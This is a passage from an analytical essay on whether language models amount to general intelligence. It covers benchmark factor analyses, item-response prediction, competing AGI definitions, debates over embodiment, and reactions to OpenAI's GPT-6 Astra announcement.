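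Both factor analyses also left out sound. To find out whether one factor covers all these formats, researchers would need to test a hundred or more models on the same problems presented as text, images and recordings. If there is only one factor, a text score should predict an image score about as well as it predicts another text score, after adjusting for each test's reliability. If images and sound have their own factors, scores should correlate more strongly within each format than across formats.

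### How much can one number predict?

A common factor can be useful for predicting benchmark scores even if it isn't a mechanism that produces them. If benchmarks are strongly correlated, a developer can estimate most of a new model's scores from a small sample of questions. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage et al., 2026) tested how well this works with 65 models and 109,564 questions from 163 tasks.

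They started from item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its simplest one-dimensional form, the probability that a model answers a question correctly is

p = σ(α × (θ − δ))

where θ is the model's ability, δ is the question's difficulty, α is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ turns any number into a probability. If α is 1 and the model's ability is one unit above the question's difficulty, the probability is 73 per cent.

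If the formula gives each model only one ability, a stronger model is more likely to answer each question correctly, as long as α is positive. The formula therefore can't represent a model that is better than another at law but worse at coding. To allow for this, Krumdick and colleagues kept a general ability that affects every question and added several further dimensions, with weights that depend on the question. In each trial they fitted the formula to 55 models and tested it on the other 10. After seeing a new model's answers to just 16 questions, they could predict its scores on 112 other tasks with an average error of less than 7 percentage points. With 128 questions, the error fell below 6 points. The version with several dimensions predicted better than the version with one.

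The scores have so much in common that 16 well-chosen questions reveal a great deal about a model, but a single number leaves out some real information. The tasks were also new only in a limited sense, because the formula had already been fitted to 55 other models' answers on all of them. It could therefore account for how hard each question was and which skills it needed. Its success does not show that anyone could predict scores on a kind of task that no model has tried. The main analysis also left out reasoning models, the group in which Krakauer suspects a second dimension.

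The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, summarises a model's results across many benchmarks as one number. Comparing models with any such index assumes that one dimension is enough. This is a reasonable approximation for text benchmarks, where one factor explains most of the variance. But two models with the same index can still have different strengths, and a rise in the index doesn't show which abilities improved. Using an index based mainly on text benchmarks to predict how well a model reads diagrams or controls a robot would be risky.

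### Generality without intelligence

Since a general factor doesn't establish a general ability, researchers could stop looking for such an ability and measure how much a model can do. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard recommend this in *On the Measure of a Model* (2025). They argue that tests of "intelligence" rest on three assumptions: that a good system performs many tasks (generality), that some fixed set of tasks can represent what matters (stability), and that a real capacity called intelligence explains success (realism). They consider only generality necessary. They add that scores on supposed tests of intelligence, such as ARC-AGI, poorly predict which models people prefer or which do better at practical work.

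Dhar and colleagues illustrate this with three engineers who each build a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. One engineer optimises the robot for all three sports, and it learns them all. Another assumes that handball and badminton are enough, and the robot fails at polo. The third looks for an underlying "athletic intelligence" and fails because the sports make incompatible demands. The example shows that an engineer can aim for breadth without believing in a general ability. It isn't evidence against such an ability, because Dhar and colleagues stipulate that the sports are incompatible. They also say that the successful robot learns a representation that transfers across all three sports, which sounds very much like the shared capacity they want to do without.

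They also use "generality" for two different quantities. They first define it as average performance over a distribution of tasks. Later they turn to the curve of success against difficulty, arguing that an average is not enough because one system might fail only on trivial tasks and another only on the hardest. This is a good reason to measure evenness.

They credit the 2021 measure for evenness but use a different formula for spread. It adds up the squared differences between the difficulty of each task a system succeeds on and the average difficulty of those tasks, then takes the square root. The table compares the two formulas on the ten tasks from the earlier example.

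| Tasks solved | Average score | Spread, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues | Spread, Dhar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 (system A) | 50% | 0 | 3.2 |
| 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 (system B) | 50% | 4.5 | 6.3 |
| All ten | 100% | 0 | 9.1 |
| Only task 10 | 10% | 4.2 | 0 |

Both formulas rank A as more general than B, and in the version by Dhar and colleagues, B's spread is exactly twice A's. But their version also rates a system that solves only the hardest task as perfectly general, and a system that solves every task as the least general of the four. The original formula avoids this problem, so the mistake doesn't necessarily undermine their case for measuring evenness.

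They also offer a theorem to show that testing on many tasks gives stronger guarantees about new ones. According to the theorem, the error in estimating a model's overall performance shrinks in proportion to 1/√(nm), where n is the number of tasks and m is the number of questions in each. However, an earlier step in their proof contains a separate error term, proportional to 1/√n, that reflects the differences between tasks, and they omit this term from the final result without justification. Adding more questions to each task does not reduce this term. With four tasks and a million questions in each, 1/√(nm) is 0.0005 but 1/√n is 0.5.

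Even a corrected theorem would apply only if researchers drew their test tasks at random from the same distribution as the tasks people will later want done. Dhar and colleagues reject the idea of a fixed set of important tasks but still ask for a "diverse and representative" sample, and someone has to decide what it should represent. A company that needs customer emails answered can sample from its own inbox, but nobody can draw a representative sample of everything people might ever ask a model to do.

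The proposal therefore works best for people who know roughly what they want a model for, because they can measure its performance on those tasks without a theory of intelligence. For a task unlike any in the test, a high average supports a prediction only if something that produced the earlier successes will also help with the new task. Dhar and colleagues say that appealing to intelligence brings no practical gain, but Krumdick and colleagues' predictions improved when they allowed for abilities that no single task measures directly. Those abilities are statistical summaries and may correspond to nothing in particular inside a model. Finding out would take experiments that change one ability and check what happens to the others.

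## Do these abilities amount to general intelligence?

Scores alone cannot show whether language models are generally intelligent, so people who believe they are must rely on other arguments. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argue from instructability, while four researchers in California argue that general intelligence best explains what the models do. Critics dispute some of the facts in both arguments and also disagree about what "general intelligence" means.

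### From instructions to general intelligence

In the Noema essay, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argue in roughly these steps.

1. A system is narrow if it can do only the tasks that its engineers chose.
2. In-context learning extends a frontier model's range to any task that a user can describe.
3. Such a model is competent at almost any information task that people can do, describe and score.
4. This generality separates general from narrow intelligence. Speed, reliability and ease of use can come later.
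5. Frontier models are therefore already AGI, though flawed.

The fourth step rests on a comparison with ENIAC, a computer from 1945. ENIAC was slow and unreliable by later standards, but engineers could program it with sequences, loops and conditional instructions, which made it useful for far more tasks than its predecessors. People now call it the first general-purpose electronic computer, and Agüera y Arcas and Norvig expect people to see the language models of 2023 as a similar first for general intelligence.

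The second step is sound if "range" means the tasks a user can ask for. It does not establish that the models are competent at those tasks, as their failures on IFBench show.

The comparison with ENIAC obscures this gap. Once engineers had set up a program correctly, ENIAC would carry it out unless a part failed, whereas a model can be given a clear description of a task and still do something else. No one thinks ENIAC was intelligent because it could run many programs, so the argument depends on how well models perform tasks as well as how many they can attempt.

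### Have the goalposts moved?

In *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2023) accuse Agüera y Arcas and Norvig of changing the standard for AGI. Marcus had drawn up criteria for AGI after consulting Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg, two of the people who introduced the term. He and Davis considered reliability the criterion that models missed most clearly. They also asked Legg about the Noema essay and took his reply as confirmation that it had lowered the standard.

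The history of the term partly supports the complaint about goalposts. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), the physicist Mark Gubrud used "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, and Legg independently suggested it as a book title a few years later. By then people were calling chess programs and spam filters "artificial intelligence", and the book's contributors wanted a name for the field's original ambition. But they did not agree on a score that would count as achieving it. The complaint therefore shows that the Noema essay used the term more loosely than some of its originators did, but not that the ability the essay describes is unimportant.

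Marcus and Davis also reject the third step on factual grounds. In 2023 models could not reliably multiply five-digit numbers, follow the rules of chess or write a biography without inventing details. Some of these examples are now outdated. Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's figures, GPT-6 Astra scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. The demand for reliability is less dated, because a model can solve a very hard problem and still make mistakes on easy ones.

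Marcus and Davis's logical objection is stronger. The Noema essay claims that models already have the most important parts of AGI. Marcus and Davis reply that nobody can know which parts matter most until someone has built AGI. For instance, if planning with a detailed model of the world turned out to be essential, in-context learning might look like a minor component. The same uncertainty applies to their guess that AGI is a few paradigm shifts away.

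One objection is that finding new uses for a technology doesn't make it generally intelligent. Engineers designed graphics processors for video games, and people later used them to train neural networks. Physicists built the World Wide Web to share papers, and others turned it into a marketplace. These examples show that usefulness doesn't prove intelligence, but they leave out what is distinctive about instructability. A programmer had to write new software before a graphics processor could train a network, whereas describing a new task to a language model in ordinary words is sometimes enough to get it to do the task.

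### An inference from behaviour

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary in Nature, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue more from how people judge one another's intelligence than from any one ability. People infer that someone is intelligent from what she says and does, without inspecting her brain, because intelligence is the best explanation. Chen and colleagues think that fairness requires the same inference for machines, and that current language models already give enough evidence for it.

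Erika Johnson's article for the University of California describes a standard for general intelligence based on individual people. The standard requires breadth, meaning ability in several fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance within them. It does not require perfection, mastery of every field, a humanlike way of thinking or superhuman ability, since no individual person has all of these. The evidence is then sorted into tiers.

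| Tier | Evidence | Do models meet it, according to Chen and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Basic literacy and adequate conversation | Yes |
| Expert | Gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problems in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning | Yes |
| Superhuman | Revolutionary scientific discoveries | Not required, since few people meet it |

For the first tier, they cite a test from March 2025 in which judges took GPT-4.5 to be human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they did the actual humans. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus (2026), in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, reply that Turing tests are easy to game. Eugene Goostman, an earlier chatbot, reportedly passed one by exploiting superficial cues and gullible judges. The expert tier is more demanding, but models may have practised the tasks it tests.

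The same exam score can be good evidence of general ability in a person and weak evidence of it in a model. Suppose, for illustration, that a system with general reasoning ability would pass a law exam 90 per cent of the time, while a system with only a collection of separate skills would pass 5 per cent of the time. Passing is then 18 times as likely if the system has general ability. If training on thousands of similar questions raises the second system's chance to 80 per cent, the ratio drops to about 1.1, and passing is almost no evidence of general ability. The same rule of inference applies to people and models, so interpreting their scores differently can follow from using all the evidence and need not be a bias against machines.

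Agüera y Arcas and Norvig themselves warned in 2023 that a model may pass a well-designed exam because its developers tuned it narrowly to that kind of question, whereas a human who passes probably has many related skills. Tests with new tasks are therefore better evidence than exams for Chen and colleagues' conclusion.

### Could something unintelligent behave the same way?

Commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objects that an unintelligent machine could in principle produce any behaviour that Chen and colleagues accept as evidence. It would only need a huge table with a suitable reply to every possible input. The machine would pass every typed test, but the only intelligence involved would be that of the people who wrote the table.

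Such a table could never exist, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible inputs of 100 tokens, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Maudlin accepts that the table would be impractically large but considers this irrelevant, because the example only has to show that intelligence is not the same as behaviour.

A look-up table could in principle produce the same behaviour without intelligence, but Chen and colleagues need only the weaker claim that intelligence is the best explanation of the behaviour. No real model could be such a table. A large collection of practised skills is a more serious alternative explanation, so Maudlin's further point, that the inference should take into account how a system came about, is more useful. In his comparison, a shopper can normally recognise an apple at a glance, but not if they know that someone has been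 making convincing imitations.

Alfredo Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, also objects to treating people and models alike. He argues that Chen and colleagues treat both as black boxes and judge them by their outputs, although only the human mind is a black box. Engineers built language models and know that they work by statistically optimising token prediction. In his view, this already explains the models' behaviour, so there is no need to infer intelligence. He argues that to establish AGI, someone would have to show that the known mechanism could not fully account for what a system does.

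The same process can be both mechanical and intelligent. A computer program's mechanism accounts for everything it does, so if having a mechanical explanation ruled out intelligence, no program could be intelligent, however capable it was. The same rule would exclude humans if neuroscientists one day explained every human action in terms of nerve cells, but people would not conclude that humans had never been intelligent.

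Knowing how developers train a model also leaves much of its behaviour unexplained. Models that add correctly and models that don't have both learned to predict tokens. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the Nature commentary, told Johnson that researchers had built highly capable systems without understanding why they succeeded. Vannacci replies in *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, a longer essay on the subject, that a system can be very complex without being mysterious in principle. That is fair, but researchers needed the experiments on task vectors and attention heads because knowing how the models were trained didn't tell them which procedures the models had learned.

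Quattrociocchi and colleagues offer evidence that people and models can reach the same answers in different ways. In one experiment, people and models judged the reliability of news sources, and their classifications often matched. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people often became less confident or withheld judgement, while the models tended to answer confidently even when the input explicitly mentioned the uncertainty. A user who looked only at cases where the two agreed would not notice this difference.

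This doesn't prove that the models lack intelligence, since Chen and colleagues allow for nonhuman forms of it. But it weakens the inference that a model that behaves like a person on some tasks will do so on others. A person who classifies familiar sources well will probably hesitate over an obscure one, and a model that classifies the familiar ones equally well may not.

### Autonomy, errors and slow learning

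In much of their commentary, Chen and colleagues argue that various human traits, such as autonomy, are unnecessary for general intelligence. They accept that current models do not form independent goals, but compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which they describe as giving accurate answers only when asked. They argue that such an oracle would be intelligent even if it never acted on its own initiative.

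Will Conner, another philosopher writing on Daily Nous, thinks this argument is too hasty. He argues that a generally intelligent system plausibly must be able to form new goals in unfamiliar situations and pursue them adaptively. The dispute is partly about a definition, but part of it can be tested. A model without ambitions of its own can still work out an unstated goal, as the games in ARC-AGI-3 require. A harder question is whether it can also decide what is worth doing when there is no goal to find, and the oracle comparison doesn't address this.

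Chen and colleagues also argue that errors don't disqualify a model, because people have false memories and biases and often state them with confidence. A reader on Daily Nous replies that a philosophy professor can usually tell you which of her answers are likely to be wrong, while a model's errors are much less predictable. The news experiment supports that reply and suggests that checking whether a system's confidence falls when its accuracy does is better than counting its errors. If a system is right nine times in ten when it claims 90 per cent confidence, a user can decide which answers to check.

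Critics point out that models need far more examples to learn than children do. Chen and colleagues answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level plays as well as one who took a year. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* also argues that evolution gave people a kind of pretraining long before birth.

The chess comparison works as long as the rules stay the same. If they changed, the player who had learned in one year would probably adapt sooner, and many people consider adapting to change part of general intelligence. In-context learning also complicates the criticism, because a model that needed trillions of tokens in pretraining may then learn a new task from two examples. Most of the model's slow learning happens before anyone uses it, so pretraining and in-context learning need separate tests.

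The philosopher P. D. Magnus objects to the question itself in *Turing cycles*. He regards human-level intelligence as a "complicated grab bag of abilities", so the answer may be yes in one sense and no in another. He adds that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term that many people associate with superintelligence or science-fiction robots. Readers who accept the careful argument for general intelligence may therefore come to believe a much stronger claim.

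### What do the leading definitions require?

In 2023 Google DeepMind researchers led by Meredith Ringel Morris proposed a framework called Levels of AGI, which separates the breadth of a system's abilities from its performance. On the performance scale, an "Emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person and a "Competent" one at least matches the median skilled adult. Higher levels require a system to reach the 90th percentile of skilled adults, then the 99th, and then to outperform all humans. The framework applies this scale separately to narrow and general systems, so it can rate a chess program as superhuman but narrow and a chatbot as general but only Emerging.

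Later papers disagree about where Morris and colleagues' framework placed the language models of 2023. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) reports their level as Emerging AGI, while Krakauer reports it as Competent narrow AI. Morris and colleagues judged models Competent at some tasks, such as writing short essays, but placed them at Emerging AGI overall because their results on most other tasks were weaker. Chen and colleagues' expert tier concerns achievements in selected fields, so a model could meet it without matching the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks.

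*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes a well-educated adult as its standard. To count as AGI, a system must have at least as wide a range of mental abilities as such a person and be at least as good at them. The paper measures this using ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used classification of human mental abilities. Each ability contributes up to 10 points to a total of 100.

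| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 received full marks for mathematics and none for storing long-term memories. The memory score is unsurprising, since in-context learning leaves a model's weights unchanged. Software can save notes and give them back to the model later, which may be enough for many tasks but isn't the same as acquiring a skill. GPT-5 was released in August 2025, so these scores are weak evidence about current models.

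*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) criticises the use of an arithmetic mean because strength in one ability can make up for failure in another. A system that scores 100 per cent on nine abilities and zero on the tenth has an arithmetic mean of 90 per cent and a geometric mean (the tenth root of the product of the ten scores) of zero. The arithmetic mean makes sense for measuring progress, but the geometric mean is closer to what people want if every ability is necessary.

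Neither average shows which abilities are necessary for general intelligence. A deaf scholar would lose points for auditory processing, but nobody would conclude that she lacked general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues ask whether an AI has the full range of abilities of a typical educated adult, whereas Chen and colleagues ask whether it has enough ability to count as intelligent at all. GPT-5 could therefore fail the first test and pass the second.

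An older definition, which Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite, comes from Legg and Marcus Hutter. In 2007 they defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula is

Υ = Σ 2^(−K) × V

where V is the reward the agent can expect in an environment, K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes that environment, and Σ adds up the results over all computable environments. Simple environments count for more. One with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with an 11-bit description has half that. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can find K for every environment, but the formula shows how an agent could be general without understanding any language.

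The definitions therefore treat this report's two abilities very differently.

| Definition | Following instructions | Handling several modalities |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Central, because it extends the range of tasks | One of five kinds of generality |
| Chen and colleagues | Useful evidence, but not a separate requirement | Not required |
| Levels of AGI | Learning new skills counts towards generality | Physical tasks add to generality but are not necessary |
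| Hendrycks and colleagues | Needed to take most of the tests, but has no score of its own | Sight and hearing contribute 20 of the 100 points, and controlling a body none |
| Legg and Hutter | No special role | No special role |

### Is a body necessary?

Some critics think that a language model given cameras and microphones still lacks something that people get from having bodies. In a 2025 essay, *AGI Is Not Multimodal*, Benjamin Spiegel argued that general intelligence has to include solving problems in the physical world, such as repairing a car or untying a knot, and that joining separate modalities into one model will not produce that intelligence. He argued that researchers should instead treat interaction with an environment as primary.

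Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, often makes a related comparison. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice, and a ten-year-old can clear a table and load a dishwasher almost at once, while AI systems that pass difficult exams have trouble with such jobs. The comparison combines the claim that machines are bad at physical tasks with the claim that they learn them slowly.

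Chen and colleagues reply that requiring a body for intelligence is a human prejudice. People would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it communicated by radio, and Stephen Hawking was no less intelligent when he could communicate only through text and synthesised speech. Johnson also reports their example of an octopus, which can control eight arms independently. Nobody thinks people are less intelligent because they can't do this.

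These replies answer the claim that intelligence requires movement, but they are less effective against the claim that learning requires it. Hawking could walk and handle objects throughout his childhood, so his later life shows that someone can keep his intelligence after losing most movement, but not that he could have acquired it without a body. Conner makes a similar point on Daily Nous. Many people emphasise embodiment because they think intelligence depends on adapting to feedback from an environment, and this feedback need not come through a human body.

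Daniel Story notes on Daily Nous that Chen and colleagues first define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, then dismiss motor control as a human peculiarity. If controlling a hand is a cognitive task, the alien who communicates by radio may be intelligent but does not meet their definition. They could avoid this problem by limiting the definition to non-physical tasks, as Levels of AGI does.

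Commenters on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) discuss whether the models' lack of experience is a permanent obstacle. One cites a test by the statistician Gary Smith, who asked models to draw a possum with labelled body parts. They drew the animal well but placed the labels almost at random, such as "ear" beside a foot. The commenter blames the models' reliance on text, since a child knows from experience where ears are. A computer-vision specialist replies that the more likely cause is how developers connect vision components to language models, and expects better training to fix the problem within a few years.

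If he is right, the possum test shows a temporary weakness in perception and drawing. But Brian Leiter, who runs the blog, raises a problem that more sensors or a robot body may not solve. He reports that models decide legal cases more like law students than like judges, because they learn from written opinions, which often leave out considerations that influenced the decision. To learn those considerations, a model would need records of how judges actually reach decisions, or experience working with judges.

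A weaker view is that a body contributes to some human achievements but isn't necessary for all intelligence. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) lists embodiment with invention, complex inference and self-awareness as ingredients of the most distinctive human accomplishments, such as symphonies and scientific theories. On this view, a system without a body could still be generally intelligent but have different strengths. Robot experiments can't yet settle the question. GPT-6.1-Sol controlled simulated robot arms with some success after learning mostly from other material, but simple object-moving tasks don't show whether such a model could learn a trade.

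### The claims about GPT-6 Astra

The argument became much more public when OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, closed the press briefing by welcoming reporters to the AGI era. Huxiu reported that when asked whether this was an official declaration, he said AGI was no longer tied to OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft and had become more of a concept about the company's mission. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) quotes him as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

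Earlier in the year, Brockman had said he was "70 to 80%" of the way to calling it AGI, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (2026). He expected AGI within a couple of years and thought it would be "jagged", but with a minimum level of competence at almost any intellectual task people do on a computer. This prediction is more useful than his welcome to the AGI era because someone could test it.

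Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, wrote on 6 September that AGI had arrived, but did not define it. In an earlier interview he had made the same claim by a very low standard, an AI agent that creates an app briefly worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero. Huang also has a commercial interest in the claim, because Nvidia sells the chips on which OpenAI trained Astra.

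The AGI Society, an organisation for AGI researchers, compared Astra's published results with tests that researchers had proposed over several decades. It found no generally accepted test of AGI. Nobody had directly evaluated Astra on the abilities involved in some older proposals, such as making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen or completing a university course as a robot student. Astra's results on newer tests varied widely, from 97.6 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4 to 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench. The benchmarks differ in difficulty, so these figures alone don't show how uneven Astra's abilities are.

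The society also warns against combining the achievements of different systems. Within days of the two claims, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations that describe fluids. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra helped to formalise and check it. If one model proves theorems and another controls a robot, the company has developed both abilities, but this does not make either model general.

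Gary Marcus judged Astra by ten tasks he had drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. The two had agreed that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* (2026) reports Marcus's estimate that Astra might manage one or two, though this is not the result of a trial. The list still has an advantage over Huang's announcement, because Marcus chose the tasks before seeing the model and named a result that would count against him.

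Other commentators largely agreed about what Astra could do but reached different verdicts. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* (2026), the consultancy Forrester concludes that Astra meets a definition of AGI that Forrester had published 13 months earlier. Stefan Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, calls Astra "proto-AGI". He sees a major advance in computer use and rapid learning but no evidence of robust ability across all of ordinary life. He reads Brockman's remark as a claim about history, like dating the smartphone era from a very limited early phone.

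Huxiu gives two reasons for caution about leaving such systems to work alone. On one measure it cites, the length of task a model can handle falls from 12 hours to 70 minutes when the required success rate rises from 50 to 80 per cent. It also describes a San Francisco shop run entirely by an AI, which fell behind on the rent and approved staff leave indiscriminately. The shop lost $62,000 in four months. This is a single case, and many human owners lose money too, but running a business requires noticing which problems matter, which most benchmarks don't test because they state the problem in advance.

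### Jagged capability

Many people on both sides now describe models as jagged, meaning much better at some tasks than at others that seem no harder. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, suggested the term "jagged AGI" in 2025 for systems that are superhuman in enough areas to change how people work but unreliable enough that users still need expertise to know where to trust them. People can use the term to acknowledge that the systems are very broad without implying that they are dependable everywhere.

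In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that a person who has one skill often has similar ones, but that this isn't true of AI. She cites a study by Apple researchers in which irrelevant details in simple word problems made several models perform much worse. A pupil who can work out how many apples are left in a basket can usually ignore a remark about the apples' size.

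Mitchell's claim is compatible with the strong general factor in benchmark scores, because the general factor comes from comparing models with each other, while Mitchell's claim is about how one model performs across tasks. Suppose three models score 90, 80 and 70 on essays, and 30, 20 and 10 on tracing lines. The correlation across models is perfect, and the best writer is also the best at tracing. But each model scores 60 points lower on tracing than on essays, so anyone who assumed good writing implied good tracing would be badly wrong.

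An AI's uneven abilities matter more under some definitions of general intelligence than others. Chen and colleagues' definition allows for them, since people also have uneven talents. Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, considers a stricter standard, under which an employer would prefer an AI to a person for almost any job. One missing skill can make an AI fail this standard. For example, an assistant that drafts excellent contracts but sometimes sends them to the wrong client still needs a person to check its work.

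Some people reply that the intelligence is already there and developers only need to build a better harness. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show that a harness can matter a great deal. Todd answers that some gaps seem to be in the models' own skills, and that a system doesn't yet exist if nobody has built a necessary part of it. Only the complete system matters to a user, but if a model succeeds as soon as the harness keeps the model's notes, that is evidence that the model had already learned the ability.

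### Which disagreements are only about the word?

One way to test whether the disagreement is about definitions is to drop the terms "AGI" and "general intelligence" and ask what each side expects a system to do. Forrester and Bauschard would then have little left to argue about, since both describe Astra as broad, impressive and unreliable. Chen and Story could likewise agree on everything a disembodied alien can do and still disagree about whether it fits the definition. More experiments would not settle either disagreement.

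Other disagreements remain after the change of vocabulary. Brockman expects models to be at least minimally competent at nearly every intellectual task people do on computers, while Marcus expects them to keep failing in unfamiliar situations. Researchers could settle this by agreeing, before testing, on a varied set of new tasks, a required success rate and a limit on human help. If Spiegel is right that a body is necessary for learning about physical problems, models trained on text and video should stop improving at them before reaching human level, and experience of acting in the world should take the models further.

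*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) makes a stronger factual claim, that AGI is impossible because its developers would have to model systems that mathematics cannot adequately model. Critics reply that brains are physical systems, which a computer could in principle simulate, and that models keep gaining abilities on benchmarks. The first reply may be true without helping anyone build such a machine. The second does not depend on modelling a brain, because developers train language models on what people have written and do not try to copy the process that produced it. Defenders of the impossibility argument therefore need to identify tasks that no such training could teach, and their case weakens whenever a system learns one.

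The dispute with Vannacci is of a third kind, about explanation. He and Chen and colleagues could agree on every output and every detail of the mechanism and still disagree about whether "intelligence" explains anything the mechanism does not. A better benchmark would not settle this. *What General Intelligence Requires* makes the related argument that higher scores are not evidence that a model meets the structural requirements for general intelligence, because current benchmarks don't test all of them. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig call such criticism prescriptive when it requires a system to work in a certain way even after it passes the test. They would change the test instead. This is reasonable if the structure affects behaviour, because a better test could then detect it.

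How people define AGI can have practical effects, even if the choice is purely verbal. Some terms of OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft once depended on reaching AGI, and Huxiu reports that the companies have since replaced that condition with fixed dates. A contract needs a threshold that both parties can recognise, and no definition of AGI provides one that everyone accepts.
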